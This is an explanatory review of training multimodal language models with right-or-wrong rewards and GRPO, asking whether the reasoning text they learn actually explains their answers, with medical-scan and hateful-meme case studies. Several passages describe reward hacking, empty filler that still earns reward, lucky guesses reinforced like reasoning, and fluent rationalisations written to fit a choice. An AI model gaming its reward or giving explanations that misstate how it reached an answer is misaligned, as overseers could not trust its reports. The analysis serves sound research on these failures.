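# Training multimodal language models to explain their answers from right-or-wrong rewards alone

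## Explanations, rationales and right-or-wrong rewards

A multimodal language model takes text and images, video or sound as input and writes text. Researchers have tried such models on radiology scans, hateful memes, and recordings of speech and background noise. For many of these tasks, an answer without an explanation is of limited use. A radiologist wants to know what in the scan indicates a fracture, and a content moderator wants to know why the system flagged a meme.

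One way to get an explanation from a model is to tell it to write one before it answers, then train it by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. The training provides no explanations to copy and doesn't grade the ones the model writes. The method spread quickly during 2025, largely because right answers are easy to check, while good explanations take a lot of work to write. Its effect on the explanations is harder to determine than its effect on the answers, which is easy to measure.

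### From pixels to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses all the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it, and repeats. A separate network, the vision encoder, converts images into vectors so that the model can process them too.

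According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors, and one more layer resizes each vector to the width that the language model uses. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL shrinks the grid with a small trained network that merges each 2-by-2 block of features into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models, the patch vectors join the language model's context just as word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Sound is handled in much the same way. In *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the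 dominant design as an audio encoder, followed by a projector that converts its output, and then a language model.

When the model writes its reasoning first and its answer second, the probability of the whole response splits into two factors. In words instead of the survey's symbols:

P(reasoning, answer | input) = P(reasoning | input) × P(answer | input, reasoning)

Both factors are conditioned on the input, including the picture. When the model writes the answer, it has both its own reasoning and the picture in context, and nothing in the architecture forces it to base the answer on the reasoning.

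### Copying a text, or scoring one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target texts. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, a paper on hateful memes, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ* | earlier tokens of y*, x)

where x is the input, y* is the target text, and π is the probability that the model gives to each target token after the ones before it. Every token of the target counts, and each counts the same. If the target is a bare "B", the model learns to output letters. If the target is a paragraph of radiology followed by "B", the model learns to write paragraphs like that one, mistakes included.

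Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each complete response, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. A rule gives each rollout a numerical reward. Training makes the tokens in high-reward rollouts more likely and those in low-reward rollouts less likely. The usual algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts for the same question.

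A *rationale* is a written explanation of why an answer is right, and an *annotated* rationale is one that a person or a stronger model supplied as training data. A *chain of thought* is whatever text a model writes before its final answer, whether or not it explains that answer. Papers often use "rationale" and "chain of thought" interchangeably, which assumes that the text before an answer explains it. That assumption needs testing.

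### One prompt and its score

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLM-R1*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about medical scans. Their prompt, which is typical of the field, gives the question first and then the instructions. In the printed example, the question is what the image shows, and the options are (A) cartilage degeneration, (B) labral pathology (damage to the rim of cartilage around a joint socket), (C) bone fracture and (D) tendonitis. The instructions are to work through the question step by step between opening and closing "think" tags, put the single letter of the chosen option between opening and closing "answer" tags, and write nothing outside the tags.

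A short program scores each response. The *format reward* is 1 if all four tags appear exactly once with no text outside them, and 0 otherwise. Most papers call the *correctness reward* the accuracy reward. In its pure form, it is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues also give half a point for the right choice with extra words attached. In their worked example, the model describes an MRI image of an upper-arm joint and then answers "B" with an added remark, which earns a format reward of 1 and a correctness reward of 0.5. The table compares that response with four invented ones scored under the same rule.

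| Response | Format | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reasoning in the think tags, "B" in the answer tags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One empty phrase in the think tags, "B" in the answer tags | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Detailed reasoning, "B" plus a remark in the answer tags (the paper's example) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Detailed reasoning, "C" in the answer tags | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Detailed reasoning, "B" with no answer tags around it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

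The program checks only that the think tags are present, not the text between them, so a response whose reasoning amounts to "let us look at the image" gets the same reward as one that carefully describes the joint.

Pan and colleagues point out that without the format reward, the grading program cannot find the answer. Teams differ on how much weight to give this reward. *Reinforced MLLM*, a survey of the field by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), defines the total reward as the accuracy reward plus λ times the format reward, where the developer sets λ.

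### Why written rationales are scarce

Supervised fine-tuning would be the obvious choice if good rationales were plentiful, but in medicine they are scarce. A usable rationale has to follow clinical logic, for instance by ruling out other diagnoses before confirming a cancer. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that only experienced medical professionals can write such rationales reliably, and that the cost is prohibitive. Pan and colleagues also argue that this approach is hard to scale. Both groups were promoting an alternative method, but their claim is plausible.

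Few human-written explanations of hateful memes exist, and they take a lot of work to produce. Hee, Chong and Lee (2023), in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, hired four native English speakers to write down why each meme was hateful. The annotators needed background knowledge. To understand one caption about the smell of gas, for example, the annotator had to recognise Anne Frank in the photograph. Before the main annotation began, the four went through four trial rounds, rating and discussing each other's work. Their dataset, HatReD, holds 3,304 reasons for 3,228 memes, averaging about fourteen words each. More than two years later, Mei and colleagues still called it the only open-source dataset of its kind with human-written rationales. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, have since added 1,557 more, but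 an AI agent wrote those and people only voted on whether to keep them. They are short phrases like "mock a religious group" and barely count as explanations.

Researchers commonly get around the shortage by having a stronger model, the teacher, write the rationales. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write step-by-step reasoning about memes because human reasoning traces cost too much. Their prompt included the correct label, so the teacher only had to justify a given answer rather than work it out, and the student model then learned to write similar justifications.

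Teachers also make things up. Many audio datasets rely on a text-only model that has a caption of the recording but not the recording itself. In their survey, Guo and colleagues report the worry that such a teacher will invent acoustic details, and they describe a pipeline in which a text model and an audio model build the reasoning together to prevent this. They give no error rate for the text-only teachers. The SFT loss doesn't measure whether the target text is true, so if that text includes an invented dog bark, the student is trained to reproduce it.

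### A short history

The idea of learning explanations from labels alone is older than today's language models. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used beer reviews that came with star ratings for qualities such as look and smell. One network, the generator, picked words out of the review, and a second, the encoder, predicted the rating from only those words. Training minimised the prediction error plus two penalties, one for the number of words picked and one for breaks between them, so that the generator would pick a few short phrases. The training data did not mark which phrases were right. For the appearance rating, 96% of the words the generator picked were in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a method based on attention weights and 38% for a simpler classifier.

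These rationales consisted only of words taken from the input. The encoder received only those words, so they had to be enough to produce the prediction. The think-and-answer recipe lacks this constraint, because a multimodal model that writes its reasoning first still has the image in context when it answers.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced written rationales to this line of work in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They started with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions that had answers but no explanations. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each question, and they kept the rationales that ended in the right answer as training data and discarded the rest. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it try again to write a rationale leading to that answer. They added these rationales to the training set without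 the hint. They then trained the original model on the full set and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this method reached 72.5% accuracy, against 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed that keeping only the successful rationales approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes STaR a direct precursor of the present method. They recognized that this filter can keep poor rationales, because a guess can be right whatever the reasoning. With five options, a guess is right about one time in five, and with yes-or-no questions the filter lets through a great many poor rationales. They left the problem open. A small side experiment gives some reason to doubt that human rationales are the gold standard. Twenty crowdworkers were 74% more likely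 to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones for the same questions. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales out of people, not as evidence that the model explained as well as people do.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the annotated examples altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a text-only model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that went from general pre-training to reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, both computed by rules. The team avoided neural networks as graders because it had seen models exploit them for reward without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6%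 to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer although no one had asked for longer ones.

Others applied the recipe to images within weeks. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists early versions for medical questions, object detection, spatial reasoning and image segmentation. Audio models followed, and Guo and colleagues tabulate the rewards used to train fifteen of them. All fifteen were trained with a reward for correct answers and eleven with a reward for format, but only four with a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and three with a reward for the quality of the reasoning itself.

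### Accuracy, readability and a true account

Better answers, clear explanations and transparency are separate aims, and a model can achieve one without the others. Papers on this method tend to promise all three together.

A model can answer accurately without writing an explanation. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of their medical model with reinforcement learning, one that reasoned in writing before it answered and one that had to give only the letter of its answer. Averaged over eight kinds of medical image, the letter-only version scored 72.48% and the reasoning version scored 69.91%. The gap is small, but it goes against the common assumption that writing out the steps helps.

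Text is readable if a person can follow it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved hard problems in prose that was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

A true account of how the model reached its answer is harder to get and harder to check. A model can write fluent, medically sensible text to fit a choice it would have made anyway, and Pan and colleagues raise this doubt about some of their own model's output. The word "faithfulness" can also confuse readers because it has more than one meaning. When Kmainasi and colleagues had two other models grade GPT-4.1's meme reasoning, it scored between 4.56 and 4.82 out of 5 for "faithfulness", by which they meant that the reasoning stuck to what one can observe in the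 meme. They state that the scores do not measure whether a trained model's text reflects its own reasoning. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), which continues work begun by Lei and colleagues, also treats faithfulness to the model and agreement with human rationales as different properties, to pursue side by side.

A correctness reward measures accuracy directly. It can improve the readability or truthfulness of an explanation only when writing more clearly or honestly makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

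## How a right-or-wrong reward changes the text before the answer

A correctness reward depends only on the answer, but training applies it to the whole response, so the text before the answer changes too. A short derivation shows which texts become more likely.

### Adding up over possible texts

Let x be the input, including the image, and let z be a text that the model could write before answering. The model writes z with probability π(z | x), and after writing z it answers correctly with probability c(z). Its overall chance of a right answer, p, is a sum over every possible text:

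p = Σ_z π(z | x) · c(z)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise p. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, work out the direction of the adjustment for questions with a single right answer y*, so that c(z) = π(y* | x, z). Each text contributes one term for a change in π(z | x) and one for a change in c(z). The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over texts that the model itself writes:

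∇p = E_z [ c(z) · ∇log π(z | x) + c(z) · ∇log π(y* | x, z) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and E_z is the average over sampled texts.

The term with ∇log π(z | x) changes the text. It pushes every sampled text up in proportion to c(z), but probabilities have to add up to 1, so the texts can't all gain. In the mathematics, the average of ∇log π(z | x) over the model's own texts is exactly zero, which means that subtracting the constant p from c(z) leaves the result unchanged:

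push on the text = E_z [ (c(z) − p) · ∇log π(z | x) ]

Training makes a text more likely if the model answers better after writing it than it does on average, and less likely if the model answers worse.

Suppose that for a question about a shoulder scan, the model writes one of three texts. In 20% of rollouts it describes a torn rim of cartilage, in 20% it remarks that B is often the answer to questions like this, and in 60% it writes vague filler. It answers correctly 80% of the time after the description or the remark and 30% of the time after the filler. Overall accuracy is p = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.5, so the description and the remark each get a push of +0.3 and the filler gets −0.2. Only the description explains the answer, but the remark gets the same push because the formula just compares the accuracy after each text with p.

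In ordinary training, the model also samples an answer and receives a reward of 1 or 0, which is a noisy but unbiased estimate of c(z). Zhou, Liu and colleagues propose computing c(z) directly from the probability the model gives the reference answer. They prove that this keeps the expected gradient the same and that the gradient estimate is never noisier, and usually less noisy.

The other term, with ∇log π(y* | x, z), makes the right answer more likely after any text z. The model can therefore raise p by learning to pick the right option directly from the picture, without writing better text. If the right answer becomes equally likely after every text, c(z) − p is zero for all of them, and the reward stops shaping the text.

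*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats the written reasoning as a hidden variable. By Bayes' rule, the text z appears with probability π(z | x) · c(z) / p among responses that end in a right answer. Raising p amounts to training the model on texts drawn from that distribution. In that paper, a fixed rule extracts the answer from the text, so only texts that contain the solution can be drawn. A multimodal model can also answer from the picture, so a text can come before many right answers without contributing to any of them.

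### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves the cost of that network by using the average reward of a question's G rollouts as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

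and training maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout.

The clip function limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. For a right rollout, the objective stops improving once a token's probability reaches 1 + ε times its earlier value, and for a wrong rollout once it falls to 1 − ε times that value. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right rollout reaches this limit at 12% if it started at 10%, and at 0.12% if it started at 0.1%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this asymmetry, which lets likely wording gain more probability in absolute terms than unlikely wording.

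The last part of the objective is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which averages log(π / π_ref) over the model's responses. Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as training moves probability to responses the reference model rarely produces. The developer sets the penalty's weight, β.

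Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the best possible solution under this penalty, leaving out clipping and assuming the model can represent any distribution. In this solution, each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on whether the answer is right. The ratio between the probabilities of two right responses therefore stays the same as before training.

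This can leave useful explanations rare even after training. Suppose the starting model writes a careful description in 10% of rollouts and answers correctly 90% of the time after it. In the other 90% of rollouts, it writes a stock phrase and is right half the time. Of its right responses, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%, contain the careful description. If β is small, the optimum is close to the starting model's responses with the wrong ones removed, so the careful description rises from 10% to about 17% of responses and stays there. The model now answers correctly after the stock phrase too. A real network can't adjust its answer to each question separately, because it has to apply what it learns to new questions. Writing useful text may be the easiest way for it to do that, although the objective alone doesn't require it.

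Many developers leave out the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty was meant to keep models close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model was accurate, and that a rule that checks answers is accurate on any text. This is a good argument about answers, but apart from the format reward, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that directly affects the language of the explanation. Without it, nothing corrects the text if it drifts away from ordinary prose.

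### Two right answers out of eight

With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on the share of the group that is right. That share is an estimate of p, so the same letter will do for both. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which gives

right rollout: √((1 − p)/p)  wrong rollout: −√(p/(1 − p))

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two right rollouts have the same total weight as the six wrong ones.

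| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If a rollout describes the shoulder as a knee halfway through but still picks the right answer, B, the tokens in that mistake get an advantage of 1.73, the same as the tokens that describe the tear. A single reward at the end doesn't show which steps helped, which Zhou and colleagues call the credit assignment problem in their survey.

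The last column of the table comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Setting aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, they show that the update from one group is exactly

√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the right rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones)

where k is the number of right rollouts, and a rollout's direction is the parameter change that would make it more likely. The update moves the model toward whatever the right rollouts have in common that the wrong ones lack. If "knee" turns up equally often in both, its pushes cancel over many groups. In a single group of eight, plenty of differences are accidental. If both right rollouts happen to open with "Let us look closely", training reinforces that opening too.

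### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. If each rollout is right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.25 and G = 8, this is 90%. For p = 0.01, where the model gets the question right once in a hundred tries, it is 7.7%, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted. If the model never gets the question right, no group size helps.

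Researchers call such a reward sparse. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They estimated that 44% of the problems would produce no signal with groups of eight, and that 17% would produce none even with groups of 64.

A format reward can hide the problem for a while. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on plots of labelled points, using groups of five rollouts and questions such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first training step, 58–67% of the groups for these questions contained both right and wrong answers. With blank gray images instead of plots, only 2–5% did, yet 61–64% of the groups still had nonzero advantages, because some rollouts followed the required format and others didn't. The model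 was learning to use the tags, and by step 30 it used them almost perfectly. After that, updates came only from the rare groups that contained a lucky correct answer.

### Guessing on yes-or-no questions

Mixed groups are necessary for learning, but they don't guarantee that the text improves. If the model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, whatever text it has written, a group of eight rollouts has a 99.2% chance of being mixed. But c(z) is 0.5 for every text and so is p, so c(z) − p and the expected push on the text are both zero.

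Chen and colleagues prove that the expected advantage of every rollout is zero when rewards are assigned by coin toss. Individual advantages can still be large. By their formula, the average magnitude in a group of eight is about 0.93, nearly as large as in an evenly split group with meaningful rewards. Training therefore pushes the text strongly in random directions, so a training log full of mixed groups is not evidence that the explanations are improving.

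With random rewards, the expected gradient is exactly zero only while the probability ratios stay inside the clipping range. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that it can be nonzero outside that range. Chen and colleagues found that clipping then makes the model's output less varied. A guessing model can therefore settle into a habitual way of writing regardless of the questions' content.

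Models usually do some reasoning and some guessing. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the chance of a right answer accordingly:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g

where p_r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning, and p_g is the chance of hitting it otherwise. Suppose p_r is 0.2. On a yes-or-no question p_g is 0.5, so p is 0.6, and two thirds of the right rollouts are lucky guesses. With four options p is 0.4 and half are guesses. With a free-form answer that nobody could guess, none are. A lucky guess gets the same advantage as a reasoned answer in the same group, and Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO misleads the model toward guessing.

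On average, though, training still favours reasoning over guessing on a yes-or-no question, but the signal is weaker and noisier than on a free-form question. In the yes-or-no example, reasoned text has c(z) = 1 and gets a push of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. Text that comes before a guess has c(z) = 0.5 and gets −0.1, because its unlucky rollouts outweigh its lucky ones. Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this reading. They replaced GRPO's advantage for right answers with a constant and trained a small text-only model on mathematics. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the model's average score by about 4.5 points on four tests with limited answer choices, but by only 0.2 points on four open-answer tests. DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, came close to the same overall score without addressing guessing specifically.

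### Puzzles, partial credit and medium difficulty

One response to sparse rewards is to change the questions. *Puzzle Curriculum GRPO for Vision-Centric Reasoning* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) trained multimodal models on three kinds of puzzle that a program can generate from any image and check without human labels. In PatchFit, the model picks the piece missing from an image out of several similar candidates. In Rotation, it states the angle by which the image has been turned. The reward for both is 1 or 0. In Jigsaw, the model assigns shuffled tiles to their places, and the reward is the fraction it places correctly. The model can therefore still learn from a group of Jigsaw solutions in which none is fully correct, if one places five tiles correctly and another places two.

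Jeddi and colleagues also wanted to correct what they call flat rewards, meaning that easy, medium and hard examples have nearly the same influence on training. They weight each group for the two right-or-wrong puzzles by

w(d) = 4σ · d(1 − d), with σ = 1.8

where d is the share of right rollouts. The weight is 1.8 for an even split, 0.79 for one right answer in eight, and zero for a unanimous group. For Jigsaw, d measures how many different arrangements the group produced, since two different solutions can place the same number of tiles correctly.

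They also drop the division by the standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues had criticised for giving too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. Under ordinary GRPO, a group with one right answer in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group, other things being equal. Removing the division lowers this to 44%, and adding the puzzle weighting lowers it to 19%. The weighting concentrates training on groups where right and wrong rollouts are easiest to compare, but it makes rare successes count for less, and a group that is all right or all wrong still produces no update. Only the partial credit in Jigsaw adds information that a right-or-wrong reward lacks.

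The models improved on a range of visual tests. Jeddi and colleagues also had a larger model judge whether each chain of thought supported its answer. Under ordinary GRPO, this consistency rose early in training and then fell, even while the puzzle rewards kept rising. The curriculum delayed the fall.

The same texts count as good however the training method weights the questions. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the simplest policy-gradient method maximises p averaged over questions, GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p), and sampling until a right answer turns up maximises something close to log(p), where p is the probability of a right answer. All three increase with p and depend on nothing else about the response, but they give different weight to hard questions.

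### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, the 1/|oᵢ| in the objective. Liu and colleagues show that this biases the length of the text. In the group with two right answers out of eight, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a wrong rollout of 100 tokens but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages each token less when a wrong answer is longer. Among right rollouts, the bias favours short ones, because each token gets +0.0173 in a rollout of 100 tokens and +0.00173 in one of 1,000.

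Lengthening responses have often been taken as evidence that a model is learning to think more deeply, notably in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from GRPO's length bias. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and it stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this fix when responses lengthen but accuracy stays flat.

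The bias also favors the shorter of two texts that are equally useful for answering. If a thorough explanation and a one-line remark both lead to the right answer 80% of the time, training reinforces the remark's tokens more strongly. This is one of several pressures toward very short reasoning.

### Four premises

The case for expecting good explanations from a correctness reward rests on four premises:

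1. The starting model sometimes writes text that explains the answer well.
2. Such text raises the chance of a right answer.
3. The model can't answer the question as well without the image or sound.
4. Nothing cheaper earns the reward.

GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes. If a model properly rules out other diagnoses in one rollout out of a thousand, a group of eight contains such a rollout 0.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues checked several text-only models before training and found that all of them could reach right answers to mathematics problems within eight tries. Training therefore had right answers to reinforce, but this finding doesn't show how often a good explanation came with them.

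Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the closest published version of the argument, and it depends on the second premise. They divide chains of thought into correct ones, which are accurate and complete, and incorrect ones. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after incorrect reasoning (here β is not the KL weight), and m the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. For large groups, the expected advantages are

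correct reasoning: (1 − m)(α − β)/σ  incorrect reasoning: −m(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more common. In text-only mathematics, Wen and colleagues had another model grade the reasoning and found that it did improve, starting early in training.

Mathematics is a favourable case because faulty reasoning rarely ends in the right number. On a yes-or-no question, β is about 0.5 for uninformative reasoning, so α − β can't be much more than 0.5. The difference can also be close to zero if the model can answer correctly without reasoning. The medical model that Lai and colleagues trained to reason in writing scored slightly below the version that gave only a letter, which is a reason to doubt that α is always greater than β.

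The third premise concerns what the text has to be about. If the model can answer from the wording of the question, text that ignores the image will do just as well. To measure this before training, Ye and colleagues have the model answer each question sixteen times with the image and sixteen times without it, then take the difference between the two success rates. A large difference shows that the model needs the image to answer, but not that it needs to describe the image in words.

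"Cheaper" in the fourth premise means text that the model already writes more readily, or can learn to write more easily, and that leads to a right answer at least as often. It could be a stock phrase before an answer taken straight from the picture, or a habit of choosing the most common label. The theorem by Wen and colleagues doesn't exclude such shortcuts, because β is an average over all incorrect reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer 80% of the time (α) and incorrect reasoning 50% of the time on average (β), but one rare shortcut among the incorrect texts succeeds 90% of the time. At first α is greater than β, so correct reasoning becomes more common, but the shortcut spreads faster and raises β. Once β passes 80%, the expected advantage of correct reasoning turns negative. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as accidental correlations weaken,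 but that would happen only if the training questions offered no such shortcut.

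## Where the explanations come from

The first premise is that the starting model sometimes explains the answer well. Most experiments measure only the answers, so the evidence about where the explanations come from is indirect.

### Eliciting and teaching

Training *elicits* an ability when it makes the model more likely to write something it could already write, and *teaches* one when it enables the model to write something it previously could not. Taken literally, this definition means that training can teach almost nothing, because a language model gives some tiny probability to nearly every sequence of tokens. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore bases the distinction on what a model can produce in practice, within a limited number of attempts. What counts as new depends on that number, so a claim that a model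 has learned something new means little unless the number is given.

Li and Liu also show how elicitation can pass for teaching. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible solution changes the odds between two responses a and b as follows:

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + (R(a) − R(b))/β

where p is the probability before training, q the probability after it, and R the reward. Suppose a careful explanation with a right answer starts out a thousand times rarer than a stock phrase with a wrong one. At β = 0.2 the careful response is still about seven times rarer after training. At β = 0.1 it is 22 times more common. Someone who read one response before training and one after would think the model had learned to explain, when it had only changed how often it did so.

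The most direct way to check what the starting model could already do is to draw many samples from it. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the starting model matches the trained one at large k, it could already reach those answers. Guessing inflates pass@k on multiple-choice questions. With four options and 16 attempts, a model that picks at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once.

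Tests on new kinds of input give weaker evidence. If training on MRI scans improves answers about X-rays, the model can't have memorised the X-ray answers, but it may have used knowledge it had before training or learned a new general method. Prompting the untrained model to reason before answering is a comparison that takes less compute. If its explanations are just as good, the training didn't improve them.

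### Six hundred MRI questions

MedVLM-R1 is the best-known case of a medical model learning to explain its answers without example explanations to copy. Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and trained it on 600 MRI questions that came with answers but no explanations. Training took 300 steps, with six sampled responses per question, and lasted about four hours on two graphics processors. They then tested the model on 300 questions each about MRI, CT and X-ray images.

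| Model | MRI | CT | X-ray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.00% | 30.25% | 26.00% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untrained | 61.67% | 50.67% | 53.00% | 55.11% |
| Same model after SFT | 94.00% | 54.33% | 34.00% | 59.44% |
| Same model after GRPO (MedVLM-R1) | 95.33% | 70.33% | 69.00% | 78.22% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, untrained | 68.67% | 60.67% | 72.33% | 67.22% |

On MRI, GRPO and SFT differ by four correct answers out of 300. Nearly all of GRPO's advantage is on image types that neither model trained on, and SFT left the model's accuracy on X-rays well below its starting level. The 600 training questions contained no X-rays or CT scans, so what the model knew about those images must have come from its earlier training.

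The SFT model learned from answers alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning beats training on written rationales. All the other models also received a prompt that asked only for a letter. Pan and colleagues didn't test the untrained model with the instruction to think first, so these figures don't show how much of the gain or the explaining the prompt alone would have produced.

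The reward gave half credit for a correct choice in the wrong format, so it wasn't purely right-or-wrong. The test gave credit only for a bare letter. Training therefore partly rewarded the format that the test required, and some of the improvement may come from the model following that format more often.

The explanations vary a lot. When asked whether an image shows lungs, bladder, brain or heart, the model identifies a chest X-ray, points to the lung markings and the ribcage, and answers "lungs". A reader can check each of those claims against the picture. For an MRI scan of a spine, the options are stomach ulcer, nerve compression, cord pathology and liver cirrhosis. The model rules out the stomach and liver options because the scan shows neither organ, notes that two options remain, and correctly picks cord pathology, but gives no reason for preferring it to nerve compression. The elimination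 is valid, but it requires only recognizing that the scan shows a spine. A third response, also to a spine MRI, gives the correct answer with no explanation; it consists entirely of "To determine the correct observation from this spine MRI, let's analyze the image", followed by the letter B.

Pan and colleagues don't count how often each kind occurs. Their examples show that a 2B model can write a decent explanation for an easy recognition question. They give much less evidence that it can do so for diagnosis, where an explanation would matter most.

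The model also failed to converge on pathology and OCT images (OCT is a light-based scan, often of the retina). Pan and colleagues suspect that the starting model had seen too few such images. That would fit elicitation, since a reward can't draw out knowledge the model lacks. But Lai and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size on OCT questions and reached 99.17% accuracy on that image type. They also reached 93.51% on microscopy. They had thousands of questions, so Pan and colleagues' small training set may explain the failure better than the starting model's lack of exposure to such images.

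### Eight kinds of scan, with and without reasoning

Lai and colleagues compared a reasoning version of their model, Med-R1, with a letter-only version, a comparison that MedVLM-R1 lacks. The letter-only version lost its reward if it wrote anything outside the answer tags. Using 88,996 questions about eight kinds of medical image, they trained a separate model of each version on each kind and tested every model on all eight.

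Averaged over all 64 combinations, both versions scored far above the untrained model (38.11%) and SFT (54.07%). The letter-only version led by 2.6 points, and it was ahead on both familiar and unfamiliar images. On the image type each model trained on, the average was 98.4% without reasoning and 96.7% with it, and on the other seven types it was 68.8% and 66.1%. Some gaps were much wider. After training on MRI, for example, the letter-only model scored 79.27% on CT scans and the reasoning model 62.33%. Ultrasound is the exception, where reasoning helped by about three points. In a similar experiment across five types of question, such as naming the anatomy or grading a lesion, the versions nearly tied, at 75.22% without reasoning and 74.64% with it.

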